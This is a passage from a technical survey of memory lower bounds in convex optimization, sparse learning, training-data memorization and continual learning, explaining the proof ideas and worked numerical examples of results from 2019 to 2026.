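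The number of queries now grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, but the algorithm has to store the shape of the region. In *Open Problem*, Woodworth and Srebro (2019) analyzed a version that stores every gradient in rounded form and recomputes all its earlier centers before each query. For d = 1,000, their formulas give the following requirements for reaching an error of at most 0.003.

| Method | Queries | Memory in bits |
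|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | about 9 million | about 50,000 |
| Center of mass | about 25,000 | about 350 million |

Computing exact centers of mass is impractical, but other cutting-plane methods avoid it. Vaidya's method needs only about d cuts at a time. *Memory-Constrained Algorithms for Convex Optimization via Recursive Cutting-Planes* (Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet, 2023) shows that this method can run with order d²·log(1/ε) bits, which this section calls quadratic memory, and order d·log(1/ε) queries. Gradient descent needs order d·log(1/ε) bits, or linear memory. Cutting-plane methods also take at least order d³·log(1/ε) time, so practitioners mostly use gradient descent for large problems.

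Each method is optimal in one respect. Woodworth and Srebro proved that any algorithm needs at least d·log₂(1/(2ε)) bits of memory, which is about 9,000 bits for d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001. Their proof uses cone-shaped functions whose tips are more than 2ε apart. No answer is accurate enough for two of these functions, so the algorithm needs a different final memory state for each. The minimum number of queries is on the order of 1/ε² or d·log(1/ε), whichever is smaller. When ε is above about 1/√d, gradient descent is therefore optimal in both memory and queries, and extra memory doesn't help.

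### The open problem of 2019

Woodworth and Srebro asked what happens at higher accuracy. As far as anyone knew, a single method might need only linear memory and order d·log(1/ε) queries. It was also possible that no method could improve on gradient descent without quadratic memory. They wanted to know whether a method as simple as gradient descent could match cutting planes, but lower bounds on running time are very hard to prove, so they asked about memory instead.

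They offered $500 or a meal at a two-star Michelin restaurant for a full description of the trade-off. They also offered $200 for determining whether memory linear in d is enough to solve the problem with a number of queries polynomial in d, and another $200 for determining whether an algorithm can get close to the optimal number of queries with memory well below d². A smaller prize was available for settling whether any single combination of memory and query count between those of the two known methods is achievable.

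### A chain of directions behind a barrier

Marsden, Sharan, Sidford and Valiant proved the first trade-off in 2022, in *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory*. Apart from an overall scale, their hard function is

F(x) = max{ d⁵·max_j |a_j·x| − 1, max_i (v_i·x − iγ) }.

The vectors v₁, …, v_N form a hidden chain of random directions, which are almost perpendicular to each other in high dimensions. At the origin, the term with v₁ is the largest in the chain, so the oracle returns v₁. The oracle returns v₂ only after the algorithm has moved against v₁ far enough for the v₁ term to drop below the v₂ term. The offset γ hides each later direction until the algorithm has made enough progress on the earlier ones. The algorithm must find all N directions to get close to the minimum.

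The barrier consists of d/2 vectors a_j, each a row of d random signs. Because of the factor d⁵, a query with even a slight component along some a_j makes the barrier the larger part of F. The oracle then returns one of these rows, which contains no information about the chain. A query can reveal a new direction in the chain only if it is almost perpendicular to all d/2 rows.

An algorithm with quadratic memory can learn the whole barrier in on the order of d queries, store it, and then follow the chain without hitting the barrier again. But the barrier consists of d²/2 random bits, which no encoding can shorten. An algorithm with m bits of memory can store only about k = m/d directions that avoid the barrier, and the chain keeps requiring new ones.

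Marsden and colleagues use a game to show that an algorithm cannot store a small summary and fill in the gaps with a few queries. A player sees the barrier and writes an m-bit message about it. Later, using only the message and any rows she asks to see again, she must name k clearly different directions that are nearly perpendicular to every row. She can do this by storing k directions or by asking for all d/2 rows. If m is less than a small constant times dk, she must ask for at least d/5 rows. Naming k such directions provides order k bits of information about every row, including those she did not ask for. Because the rows are independent, the rows she asked for give no information about the others, so this information must come from her message.

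The game implies that finding k new links takes order d queries. The chain's length N is also limited. A random direction has a component of about √(k/d) within any k stored directions, so γ must be at least about that large to keep the algorithm from reaching the next link with what it has stored. The minimum of the chain part is around −1/√N, which the algorithm reaches by moving a little against all N directions. An algorithm that has not seen the last direction cannot get much below −Nγ. Missing a link therefore matters only if Nγ is smaller than 1/√N, which limits N to about (d/k)^(1/3), or (d²/m)^(1/3). At order d queries for every k links, the total is about (d²/m)^(4/3) queries.

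With about d bits of memory, this lower bound is d^(4/3) queries, compared with about d for cutting planes. The bound falls to d when m reaches d^1.25, and beyond that it adds nothing, because every algorithm needs about d queries anyway. It left open whether an algorithm with, for example, d^1.5 bits could match the query count of cutting planes.

### Raising the threshold to quadratic memory

Two papers from 2023 closed most of this gap. In *Quadratic Memory is Necessary for Optimal Query Complexity in Convex Optimization*, Blanchard, Zhang and Jaillet (2023) proved that a deterministic algorithm needs about d^(5/3)/m^(1/3) queries, which stays above d until m reaches d². A deterministic algorithm's next query depends only on the answers it has received, so they could choose each new link while the algorithm runs, perpendicular to the directions it has recently explored. This allows a much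 longer chain. Because the new links depend on the barrier, they leak information about it, and the researchers had to show that the amount leaked is no larger than the memory.

This argument doesn't cover algorithms that make random choices, because nobody can fix the chain in advance to be perpendicular to their queries. Woodworth and Srebro had considered only deterministic algorithms, citing evidence that randomness helps little in such problems, but many gradient methods used in practice are random. Chen and Peng (2023), in *Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Randomized Convex Optimization*, proved that randomized algorithms also need quadratic memory to match cutting planes. In their version of the game, the player receives a random direction after she has written her message. She has to name just one vector, which must avoid the barrier and point noticeably along the new direction. She can't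 anticipate that direction when she writes her message about the barrier, so she needs nearly d rows. Each link therefore takes nearly d queries, rather than d queries for every k links. The chain has to be shorter, with about (d²/m)^(1/6) links, for a total of d^(4/3)/m^(1/6) queries.

Their theorem requires extreme accuracy, with ε = exp(−log⁵ d). For d = 10,000, that is below 10^(−28,000).

In July 2026, Menart and colleagues removed this requirement and improved the bound to order d²/√m, up to a logarithmic factor, at an accuracy of 1/d⁷. They showed that storing a subspace is essentially the best use of memory. Once the player has written her message, an opponent can mark a subspace of about m/d dimensions such that, with high probability, all her later queries that avoid the barrier lie close to it. This holds until she has seen nearly d rows. A random new direction has only a small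 component in the marked subspace, so γ can be smaller than in Chen and Peng's proof. Menart and colleagues also added a third part to the function, a "wall" that limits the algorithm to short steps in directions it has not yet discovered. This lets them reduce γ again and fit about √(d²/m) links into the chain, each of which still takes nearly d queries.

They proved that a deterministic algorithm with m bits of memory needs at least about the smaller of d^1.6 and d^(8/3)/m^(2/3) queries. Just below quadratic memory, at d²/(128 log d) bits, the bound is still about d^(4/3). Vaidya's method needs only order d·log(1/ε) queries, using order d²·log(1/ε) bits. A deterministic algorithm with memory even a logarithmic factor below quadratic must therefore make more queries, by a factor that grows as a power of d. Earlier bounds showed a noticeable penalty only when memory fell by a power of d.

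The table gives these minimums for d = 10,000, without constants and logarithms. Every algorithm needs about 10,000 queries by the same reckoning.

| Result | Algorithms covered | 10^4 bits | 10^6 bits | Just below 10^8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marsden and colleagues | Randomized | 215,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Deterministic | 215,000 | 46,000 | 10,000 |
| Chen and Peng | Randomized | 46,000 | 22,000 | 10,000 |
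| Menart and colleagues, d²/√m | Randomized | **1,000,000** | **100,000** | **10,000** |
| Menart and colleagues | Deterministic | 2,500,000 | 2,500,000 | 215,000 |

These figures show how the bounds grow and are not guarantees for a problem of this size. At an accuracy of 1/d⁷, writing down the answer would take about 920,000 bits. The constants also matter in the proof for randomized algorithms, where the chain has N = √(d/k)/48 links, with k = 32m/d. For d = 10,000, this is less than one link even with 10^4 bits of memory. With the least memory that the theorem allows, the chain has two links only when d reaches several million.

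The bounds are also far below the number of queries that any known algorithm with linear memory needs. At an accuracy of 1/d⁷, gradient descent may need d^14 queries, while the proved minimum is about d^1.5, or d^1.6 for deterministic algorithms. A method with linear memory and d² queries would contradict none of these theorems. They show that no algorithm can achieve a near-optimal number of queries with less than quadratic memory, but it is still open whether convex optimization can be done with linear memory and polynomially many queries.

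### Finding a point in a hidden convex set

An answer is known for a harder task, the feasibility problem. The algorithm must find a point in an unknown convex set inside the unit ball, knowing only that the set contains a ball of radius ε. For each point it queries, a separation oracle either reports that the point is in the set or returns a flat surface through the point with the whole set on one side.

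Any algorithm for the feasibility problem can also minimize a convex function, because the gradient at a point separates that point from all better ones. Lower bounds for optimization therefore apply to feasibility too. The reverse does not hold, since a separation oracle returns no function values and its separating surfaces need not come from the gradients of one simple function. Blanchard and colleagues' paper on quadratic memory had already proved a stronger bound for feasibility, about d³/m queries for deterministic algorithms. But neither this bound nor those for optimization explained why gradient descent needs 1/ε² queries, a number that grows without limit as ε shrinks.

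The role of memory depends on the accuracy, and there are three regimes.

| Accuracy | Queries with linear memory | Queries with quadratic memory |
|---|---|---|
| Low: ε above 1/√d | order 1/ε² | order 1/ε² |
| Medium: from 1/√d down to roughly d^(−d) | about 1/ε² | order d·log(1/ε) |
| High: ε below roughly d^(−d) | at least (d·ln(1/ε)) to a power of about d^(1/8), at most (C·ln(1/ε))^d | order d·log(1/ε) |

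For d = 1,000, the medium regime runs from an accuracy of about 0.03 to about 10^(−3,000), so it covers almost any target someone might set in practice.

Blanchard (2024), in *Gradient Descent is Pareto-Optimal in the Oracle Complexity and Memory Tradeoff*, settled the case of linear memory in most of this regime by proving that no linear-memory algorithm can use substantially fewer than 1/ε² queries. The bound weakens as ε becomes exponentially small in d. A deterministic algorithm with d^(1+δ) bits, for δ between 0 and 1, needs roughly (1/ε)^(2(1−δ)/(1+δ)) queries. With d^1.5 bits, for example, the exponent is 2/3. If ε is 10^(−30), the algorithm needs about 10^20 queries, whereas a cutting-plane method needs on the order of 700,000 for d = 10,000. For randomized algorithms, Blanchard proved a lower bound of this kind only for memory below d^1.25 bits.

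In the proof, the hidden set contains only points that are nearly perpendicular to each of P random subspaces, with a different tolerance for each subspace. The oracle reveals as little as it can about the later subspaces, and the algorithm can't store all the earlier ones, so it has to deal with them repeatedly. Each additional subspace multiplies the number of queries by a power of d and requires dividing the smallest tolerance by another power of d. P can therefore grow as log(1/ε)/log d, and together the subspaces multiply the number of queries by a power of 1/ε.

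### Very high accuracy

In the high-accuracy regime, gradient descent is no longer the best method with linear memory. The recursive method that Blanchard and colleagues presented in 2023 splits the d variables into p blocks. With two blocks, x and y, it relies on the minimum of F over y being a convex function of x. An outer cutting-plane method minimizes this function. For each outer query, an inner cutting-plane method finds the best y and an approximate gradient for x, then clears its memory. With p blocks nested this way, the method uses order (d²/p)·ln(1/ε) bits of memory and makes (C·(d/p)·ln(1/ε))^p queries, for some constant C.

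With p = d, the method uses linear memory and (C·ln(1/ε))^d queries. For ten variables and an accuracy of 10^(−100), it needs about 4 × 10^23 queries if C is 1, compared with 10^200 for gradient descent and about 2,300 for a cutting-plane method with quadratic memory. The method requires an oracle that always returns the same answer at the same point.

Until November 2026, the best lower bound in this regime was d·ln(1/ε) queries, which holds whatever the memory. Yu and Blanchard then proved that an algorithm with d^(1+δ)·log(1/ε) bits of memory needs at least (d·ln(1/ε))^p queries, where p is about d^((1−δ)/8), for any ε up to e^(−d). Too little memory therefore multiplies the number of queries by a factor exponential in a power of d. For linear memory, the proved exponent is about d^(1/8), while the recursive method's is of order d, and the best possible exponent may lie anywhere in between.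 The proof also loses logarithmic factors in the exponent, and it can nest more than two subspaces only when d exceeds about five million, even if its unspecified constant is 1.

Yu and Blanchard's oracle reveals each hidden subspace in stages, moving to a more precise version only when a query is nearly perpendicular to the current one. A single subspace gives about log(1/ε)/log d stages. With two subspaces, the algorithm should have to repeat every stage of the second for each stage of the first, so the stage counts multiply.

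The simplest version of this design fails because an algorithm can store one vector that is nearly perpendicular to both subspaces. When the first subspace moves to its next version, it changes so little that the stored vector is still nearly perpendicular to it, and the algorithm can skip most stages of the second. Yu and Blanchard solve this by adding much more noise to the second subspace in directions where the first already restricts the queries. The noise is harmless there because the first subspace handles any query that would expose a contradiction. The early versions of the second subspace then reveal less, and what the algorithm has stored about the second subspace will probably not fit the next version of the first. For randomized algorithms, the theorem assumes an oracle that may adapt its answers to earlier queries, while an oracle fixed in advance is enough for deterministic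 ones.

### Ordinary functions and noisy gradients

These theorems are about the worst possible function or set, and the ones constructed in the proofs are unlike most functions that people want to minimize. More regular functions can be much easier. For least-squares problems, the conjugate gradient method is fast with linear memory, and accelerated gradient methods need far fewer than 1/ε² queries when the gradient changes smoothly. Bundle methods, which keep some earlier gradients, have the same worst-case guarantee as gradient descent but often do much better in practice. Another popular compromise, L-BFGS, replaces the d × d matrix of an older method called BFGS with a few vectors. Nobody has proved that BFGS, even with its full matrix, always converges on convex functions with kinks.

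The trade-off between memory and queries also depends on how exact the oracle's answers are. If each query returns a gradient from one random sample, with noise of ordinary size, order 1/ε² queries can be necessary even with a single variable and unlimited memory. When the answers are +1 or −1, finding the sign of a slope of size ε is the same problem as detecting which way a coin is slightly biased. Stochastic gradient descent achieves this rate with linear memory, so for general convex functions with such noise, more memory can improve only the constant factor. A trade-off is still possible in regression because the labels can be almost exact.

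Extra memory also doesn't improve the worst case at low accuracy. With a billion variables, 1/√d is about 0.00003, and gradient descent is optimal for any error larger than that on the scale used here. Optimizers for large neural networks usually keep a few numbers per parameter, which is linear memory, but they minimize functions that are not convex, so these bounds don't describe their performance.

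## Sparse classifiers and rare categories

Sparse classifiers, which use only a few of their many input features, are closer than parity functions to the models people train in practice. The extractor condition doesn't cover these classifiers, and most earlier memory bounds for similar tasks could not exceed the size of one sample or of the finished model. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (Brown, Bun and Smith, 2022) proved that a one-pass learner can need far more memory during training than it takes to store either a sample or the finished model.

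Let d be the number of bits in a sample, and κ the number of bits it takes to write down the best classifier in a class. A learner with enough memory can find a nearly optimal classifier by storing order κ samples, which takes order d·κ bits, leaving out logarithmic factors here and below. Brown, Bun and Smith proved that for several classes, a one-pass learner that uses close to this minimum number of samples needs nearly as much memory as storing them all. With N samples, the lower bound on memory is about d·κ²/N bits. Doubling N therefore halves the bound, whereas a parity learner that is short of memory needs exponentially more samples.

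### Categories with a few fixed features

The bounds all come from one core task. Each sample belongs to one of k categories and consists of the category's number and d bits. In each category, a few positions may have the same value in every sample, while the other bits are random. The learner doesn't know which positions are fixed. After the stream ends, it receives a category number with d more bits and has to decide whether those bits come from that category or are completely random.

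In the simplest version, half the categories have one fixed position and the rest have none. Even given all the fixed positions, a learner is right only 62.5% of the time, because random bits often fit the category by chance. The bound applies to any learner that beats guessing by a constant margin.

Suppose there are 1,000 categories and each sample has 10,000 bits. Naming one of 10,000 positions takes about 13.3 bits, so the final classifier, which stores one position per category, needs about 13,300 bits. With 13,300 samples, each category comes up about 13 times. The first sample from category 17 doesn't show which of its bits will recur. The second matches it at about half of the positions, and each further sample rules out about half of the random positions that remain. After 13 samples, only two or three random positions are left. But the learner can make these comparisons only if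 it kept the first sample, and on average it sees 999 samples from other categories before category 17 comes up again. If it kept only 100 positions, it would have a 1% chance of including the fixed one.

A simple method stores the first sample from each category and a second string that marks the positions that have not changed since. This takes 20,000 bits per category, or 20 million in total. The lower bound for this task is of order k²d/N, which is about 750,000 bits if we ignore constants and logarithms. That is 56 times the size of the final classifier. (Using 13,300 for κ in the general formula d·κ²/N would give 133 million bits, more than the simple method uses, because κ contains a logarithm that the precise bound does not.)

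With more samples, the learner can work through the categories in batches, much as a learner with few counters can search for a biased coordinate. With 133,000 samples, it can handle a tenth of the categories at a time and needs about two million bits, while the bound falls to 75,000 bits. At around 750,000 samples, the bound is no larger than the classifier.

These figures show only how the requirement grows. With the proof's constants, the bound for at most one fixed position per category is positive only if the numbers of categories and positions both exceed about 650,000.

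### Why the cost grows with the square of the number of categories

The proof starts with a stream of single bits that are either all the same or all random. Telling the two cases apart takes very little memory, but Brown, Bun and Smith show that a learner that can do it must record some information about the bits even when the stream is random. Suppose an observer watches the learner's memory and estimates how likely it is that every bit is a one. If the learner can tell the two cases apart, this estimate must fall on average when the stream is random. It can fall only if a zero affects the memory differently than a one does, so the memory must contain some information about the bits.

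The next step is to hide this stream at one of d positions and fill the others with random bits or more fixed bits. The learner isn't told which position matters, so it has to record a similar amount about each, which multiplies the memory it needs by d. Hiding the category among k others likewise multiplies the memory by k.

The second factor of k comes from waiting. What the learner records about a sample becomes useful when another sample from the same category arrives, on average k steps later. The learner can't predict when that will be, so it has to keep the information until then. Total storage, measured as the number of bits multiplied by the number of steps each is kept, is of order k²d. Spread over N steps, this requires an average memory of order k²d/N bits. A learner given the order of the categories in advance could use less memory.

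### Model classes that the bound covers

A learner for any of the classes below can also solve the core task, so the bound applies to all of them.

| Class | How the classifier works |
|---|---|
| One feature per category | Each sample names one of k categories, and one input bit, chosen separately for each category, gives the label |
| Sparse linear classifiers on pairs of features | The label is the sign of a weighted sum of products of two input bits, with at most k nonzero weights |
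| DNF formulas with k clauses | The label is an "or" of k clauses, each an "and" of two input bits |
| Sparse linear classifiers with k labels | Each label's score is a sum of order log k input bits, and the highest score wins |
| Sparse two-layer networks | The output is a weighted sum of k hidden units, each connected to at most order log k input bits |

For the class with one feature per category, the conversion gives each sample a random label and flips all its bits if the label is 1. A position that was always 0 then always equals the label, so a learner that finds good classifiers will find such positions. Many categories have no such position, and no classifier in the class can predict their labels. The bound therefore applies to learners that must do nearly as well as the best classifier in the class even when none fits the data perfectly.

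In the result for pairs of features, when k is d/2, a sample has d bits and the classifier takes order d·log d bits to write down. But a learner using close to the minimum number of samples needs about d² bits of memory, up to logarithmic factors. This is roughly the number of pairs of features, although at most d/2 of the pairs matter.

The bounds for the last two classes are weaker. In both, the model has to recognize the category from its features alone, so each category needs on the order of log k fixed positions. The proof then loses a factor of about log⁴ k, which is around 10,000 for 1,000 categories.

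The theorem also covers only a single pass. Brown, Bun and Smith conjectured that similar bounds hold for several passes, because reading n samples a times is probably no more useful than reading a·n fresh samples once. They left the proof to future work.

### An explanation for training large networks and pruning them

Engineers often train a large network and then shrink it by removing most of its connections (pruning) or training a smaller network to imitate it (distillation). A common explanation is that large networks are easier to optimize. Brown, Bun and Smith suggest that the extra parameters may also provide room during training to store details whose relevance becomes clear only later. This is their interpretation of the theorem, and they did not test it on networks.

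It describes the core task well, since the learner has to store many positions before it can discard nearly all of them. It also fits the sparse two-layer network, whose first layer has only order k·log k connections. A fully connected first layer would have k·d, roughly the amount of memory that the simple method for the core task uses.

However, the theorem counts all the memory that a learner carries between samples, so a small network trained alongside a store of old samples could satisfy the bound as well as a large network. The theorem also doesn't show that gradient training uses spare parameters in this way. And it doesn't apply to the networks that engineers prune, because those are trained by reading the same data many times.

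An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations. If small networks fail for lack of memory, they should catch up when given many more fresh samples, because having more samples lowers the memory requirement. If they fail because they are hard to optimize, extra samples might not help much.

### Details that the finished model has to keep

In the core task, the learner can discard almost everything it stored once it has found the fixed positions. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) describes tasks in which the finished model has to keep details of its training samples. The paper measures what is now called excess memorization, the information a trained model holds about its training samples beyond what it holds about the distribution they came from.

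Excess memorization is the number of bits of information a model reveals about the samples to someone who knows the distribution exactly but hasn't seen the samples. In symbols, it is the conditional mutual information I(X; M | P), where X is the samples, M is the model and P is the distribution. For 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, a model that records only the number of heads has an excess memorization of about 7.7 bits, since that number varies a little by chance, while a model that stores every toss has 10,000 bits.

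Their tasks draw n samples from n equally common categories. About 37% of the samples are the only examples of their categories. To come close to the best possible accuracy, a model must also do well on new samples from these categories, despite having only one example of each.

In one task, the model names the category of a new input from its features. Brown and colleagues tested a version with 500 categories and 1,000 features, in which each category fixes about 170 features and the rest are random. Two samples from the same category agree on about 585 features, while two from different categories agree on about 500, give or take 16. One stored sample is therefore enough to recognize its category, but not to tell which features are fixed.

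If the model kept only 100 features of each stored sample, a new input would match the correct sample on about 58 of them. The training set contains about 316 of the 500 categories, and more than a dozen of the incorrect ones would match at least as well by chance. The model therefore has to keep most of each sample, although 83% of it is noise. Brown and colleagues proved that, for large versions of this task with a small best possible error, a nearly optimal model holds at least about 72% of the bits in these single samples, and they conjectured that the true figure is close to 100%.

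The other task is a simple imitation of language modeling. Each category has a hidden string of d bits. A sample shows a noisy copy of the beginning of this string, up to a random point, and the label is the next bit. A later question may be about any bit in the string, so the model can't drop any part of the text it saw. As its accuracy approaches the best possible, it has to hold almost all the information in the samples that are alone in their category. If noise flips 10% of the bits, an observer who already knows the hidden string still learns from the model which bits were flipped, which is about 0.47 bits of information per position.

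Some of the memorized samples don't even improve accuracy. Suppose half of all samples come from a moderate number of rare categories, and the other half from an enormous number of categories so rare that they will practically never come up again. A learner with one sample from a category can't tell which kind of category it is, so it has to memorize samples from both kinds.

In the experiments, Brown and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and a small neural network on 500 samples, then tried to reconstruct samples that were the only ones in their category. The attacker knew the sample's category and could get the model's probability for that category on any input. One attack started from a random input and set each bit in turn to whichever value made that probability higher. It recovered every bit from the logistic regression model and 94% of the bits from the network. Another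 attack, which tested each bit against many random inputs, recovered about 98% from the network.

The network had stored much of this information before it could correctly classify new inputs from these categories. After about 750 training steps, it misclassified nearly all of them, yet the attack already recovered almost 90% of the bits. But the theorem concerns what can be recovered in principle, so it doesn't guarantee that an attacker can always extract the samples with reasonable effort.

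These results also imply that a model must lose some accuracy on these tasks if a method restricts what it can retain about its data. Heavy compression does this, and so does differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one sample on the model. The samples these methods would protect, unusual ones from small groups, are the ones an accurate model has to memorize.

### How memorization falls with more samples per category

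Brown and colleagues' bounds rely on categories with only one sample. If the learner draws somewhat more than n·log n samples from n categories, almost every category has several samples, and the argument no longer gives a useful bound. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) calculates how much memorization remains.

The analysis starts with a single category, called a cluster. A model receives n samples from the cluster and has to tell new members from samples of a fixed background distribution. In the Gaussian case, the cluster has a hidden center, and each sample is a faint copy of this center plus noise in d dimensions. Background samples are pure noise with the same variance. The copy is just strong enough for one training sample to suffice.

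Suppose d is 10,000 and two members of the cluster have a correlation of 0.05 in each coordinate. A model can store one training sample and compute its inner product with a new one. The result is about 500 if the new sample belongs to the cluster and about 0 if it is pure noise, give or take 100 in both cases. A cut-off at 250 gives an error rate below 1%.

Feldman and colleagues proved that, in this case, any model that beats guessing by a constant margin must have excess memorization of order d/n. In the example, a model with at most 1% error must hold more than 2,000 bits of excess information if trained on one sample, more than 200 if trained on ten, and more than 20 if trained on a hundred.

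The proof relies on how much information is lost between a training sample and a new sample. The two are related only through the hidden center, and noise obscures the center in both. By a strong data processing inequality, only a small fraction of the information a model records about its training data can be information about a new sample. For Gaussian data, this fraction is the square of the correlation between the two samples. With one training sample, the correlation is 0.05, so the fraction is 0.05², or 1/400.

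To recognize new members with 99% accuracy, the model must share more than five bits of information with a typical new member. It therefore needs 400 times as much information about its training sample, or more than 2,000 bits. The same kind of inequality shows that at most 5% of this can be legitimate knowledge of the center, so the rest is excess memorization.

More samples help because their average is less noisy than any one of them. The average therefore correlates more strongly with a new member, and less of the model's information is wasted. Feldman and colleagues give a simple method that nearly matches the bound for n up to order √d. The model averages its samples and keeps only about the first d/n coordinates of the average. In the example with ten samples, keeping 1,000 coordinates gives an error rate of about 2%.

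It isn't known how far memorization can fall in the Gaussian case once the number of samples, n, exceeds order √d. In a similar task with coordinates of +1 and −1, memorization drops to almost nothing once n is somewhat above √d·log d, because a majority vote in each coordinate then reveals the center exactly. The model can store the center, which is information about the distribution and doesn't count as excess.

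The required memorization falls much faster with the number of samples, n, in a sparse Boolean case based on the category-naming task of Brown and colleagues. Members of a cluster share on the order of √d fixed features, and their other features are random. The minimum memorization is of order d/2^(2n), for n up to order log d, and a simple method again nearly achieves it. Going from one sample to four reduces this minimum to 1/64 of its original value, compared with a quarter in the Gaussian case.

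A learner can permanently rule out a random feature as soon as it changes. With 300 fixed features among 10,000, the learner has 10,000 candidates after one sample, and 3% of them are fixed. After four samples, only about 1,500 features have never changed, and a fifth of these are fixed. Each new sample roughly doubles the share of fixed features among the candidates. The model has to distinguish the extra matches that fixed features produce from chance variation, which grows only as the square root of the number of features it checks. When the share of fixed features doubles, the model therefore needs to check only a quarter as many features.

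Feldman and colleagues also extended their results to data with many clusters, where each cluster's contribution to the total depends on how many samples it has. With 1,000 equally common clusters and 6,900 samples, only about seven clusters would have a single sample, so the earlier bound would be very weak. But each cluster has about seven samples on average, and in the Gaussian case a model has to memorize on the order of d/7 bits for each cluster, up to logarithmic factors. In general, k clusters and N samples give a total of about k²d/N bits. The same formula appears in the core task of Brown, Bun and Smith, but there it bounds memory during training rather than what the finished model retains.

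### From clusters to language models

Feldman and colleagues argue that large language models face the same problem. A language model predicts the next piece of text from what came before, so it is a classifier. Its internal representations place texts with similar meanings close together, which suggests that the data form clusters. Many of these clusters have only a few examples in the training data. To predict well in rare contexts, the model has to recognize from those few examples whether a new text belongs to the same cluster, which is the task in their theorems.

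This argument is also an interpretation, and several of its steps are uncertain. The theorems assume a fixed set of d coordinates, whereas a language model learns its representations from the same data. Nobody knows what values of d or what correlations would describe real text, so the formulas don't predict how many bits a language model must memorize.

The most doubtful assumption is that the clusters are independent, so that nothing learned about common clusters helps with rare ones. Brown and colleagues made the same assumption and called it a significant simplification for language and images. They expected weaker results to hold without it if a learner still can't tell the useful parts of a sample from the irrelevant parts. But a model trained on a lot of text may often be able to tell them apart. For example, it could learn from common documents that a phone number rarely helps predict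 the rest of a page, and then ignore phone numbers in rare documents.

Language models memorize phone numbers and addresses. Feldman and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.85% of the training data from the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. Such memorization is consistent with their account, but it doesn't show that the model needed this information to be accurate.

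## Tasks and predictions that arrive in sequence

A learner that reads fresh samples from an unchanging source can often make up for a small memory by waiting, because samples like the ones it discarded keep arriving. If the source changes, similar samples may never arrive again.

Chen, Papadimitriou and Peng (2022), in *Memory Bounds for Continual Learning*, studied a learner that faces k tasks one after another and must end with a single function that does well on all of them. Each task is a distribution of labeled inputs. During a task, the learner can draw any number of samples from it and do any amount of computation on them. Only what the learner carries from one task to the next counts as memory. Some function in a known class labels every task correctly, but the learner's function doesn't have to belong to that class.

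Each input takes b bits to write down, and ε is the largest error the final function may make on any one task. The richness of the class, d, is its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. For functions that answer 0 below a cutoff on a line and 1 above it, d is 1, because no cutoff can give 1 to the lower of two points and 0 to the higher.

A learner can find a good function for one task from order d/ε samples, up to logarithmic factors. If it stores that many samples from each of k tasks, at b bits per sample, it needs order k·d·b/ε bits. Chen and colleagues proved that for some classes, a one-pass learner needs at least this order of memory. Any function in the class can be written down in order d·b bits. With 100 tasks and an error of 1%, the learner therefore needs about 10,000 times as much memory as it takes to write down the function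 that solves all its tasks, ignoring constants.

Unlike Brown, Bun and Smith's bound for categories with fixed features, this bound doesn't fall as the number of samples grows, because extra samples from the current task don't replace what the learner has forgotten about earlier tasks.

### A final task that shows which details mattered

To define the class of functions, the proof divides the inputs into many blocks, and each block into d square grids of points. Each function in the class assigns the label 1 to every input outside one block. In each grid of that block, it assigns 1 to the points on a single line and 0 to the rest.

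The first k tasks contain points from one line in every grid of every block, all labeled 1. A learner that always answers 1 makes no errors on these tasks. The last task contains points labeled 0, all from one block. The learner now has to tell the lines in that block from the points around them, but it can no longer draw samples from the task that contained those lines. It could not know in advance which block the last task would use, so it must have stored the lines in all of them.

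Each line takes on the order of b bits. The factor 1/ε comes from spreading each early task over about 1/(100ε) blocks. A function with error ε on the whole task could make all its mistakes in one block, but it would still be wrong on at most 1% of that block's points. The learner therefore needs fairly accurate information about d lines in each of k/(100ε) blocks.

Proofs of this kind usually divide the stream between two people, Alice and Bob. Alice sees the first part and sends Bob a message, which represents the learner's memory. Bob sees the rest and gives the answer. This method doesn't work here because Bob can answer correctly without Alice's message. He can give the function that assigns 0 to exactly the points in his own task and 1 to everything else, which makes no mistakes on any task.

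A real learner could not store such a function. If a grid has p points on each side, Bob's points leave out about p/5 lines, only one of which is the line Alice saw, and listing them would take far too much memory. Chen and colleagues therefore added a third person, Charlie, who receives a message from Bob and has to label one test point. This means the final function also has to fit into a message. For a single grid, they proved that Charlie will often be wrong unless Alice's message has order log p bits or Bob's has more than √p bits. Since p is about 2^(b/2), up to a smaller factor, √p bits is far too much for Bob to send when b is large. Alice doesn't know which grid Charlie's point will come from, so she has to send order b bits about each grid.

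The proof uses lines because single points would be too easy to summarize. If only one point in each grid had label 1, Alice could divide the grid into 100 random groups and name the group that contains the point. Charlie would answer 1 for every point in that group and would be wrong on only about 1% of the points labeled 0. Naming the group would take about seven bits per grid, however large the grid is, so the bound would not grow with b.

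### Going through the tasks again

A learner needs far less memory if it can go through the whole sequence of tasks several times. Chen and colleagues gave a method that makes c passes and uses about (k/ε)^(2/c)·d·b bits, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on c. For k = 100 tasks and an error of ε = 1%, the factor multiplying d·b is about 10,000 with one pass, 100 with four and 10 with eight. With about 37 passes, the memory needed is close to what a single function takes.

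Like the learner of Gonen and colleagues, theirs uses boosting. It takes a majority vote of several imperfect functions and skips samples at random to concentrate on its earlier mistakes. In each pass, the learner fits one new function to a small training set collected from all the tasks. It gives each arriving sample a weight that grows with the number of stored functions that mislabel it, then keeps the sample with a probability that depends on that weight.

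If each function is wrong on at most a fraction α of its own weighted mix of inputs, the majority vote after c passes is wrong on at most about (4α)^(c/2) of an even mix of the tasks. With eight passes in the example, α can be about 2%. The vote is then wrong on at most 0.005% of the even mix, which means at most 0.5% of any one of the 100 tasks. The learner can use the rest of its 1% error allowance to ignore the most heavily weighted inputs, which would otherwise make it reject nearly all the other samples. With four passes, each function can be wrong on at most about 0.2% of its mix, so the learner has to store about ten times as many samples to train it.

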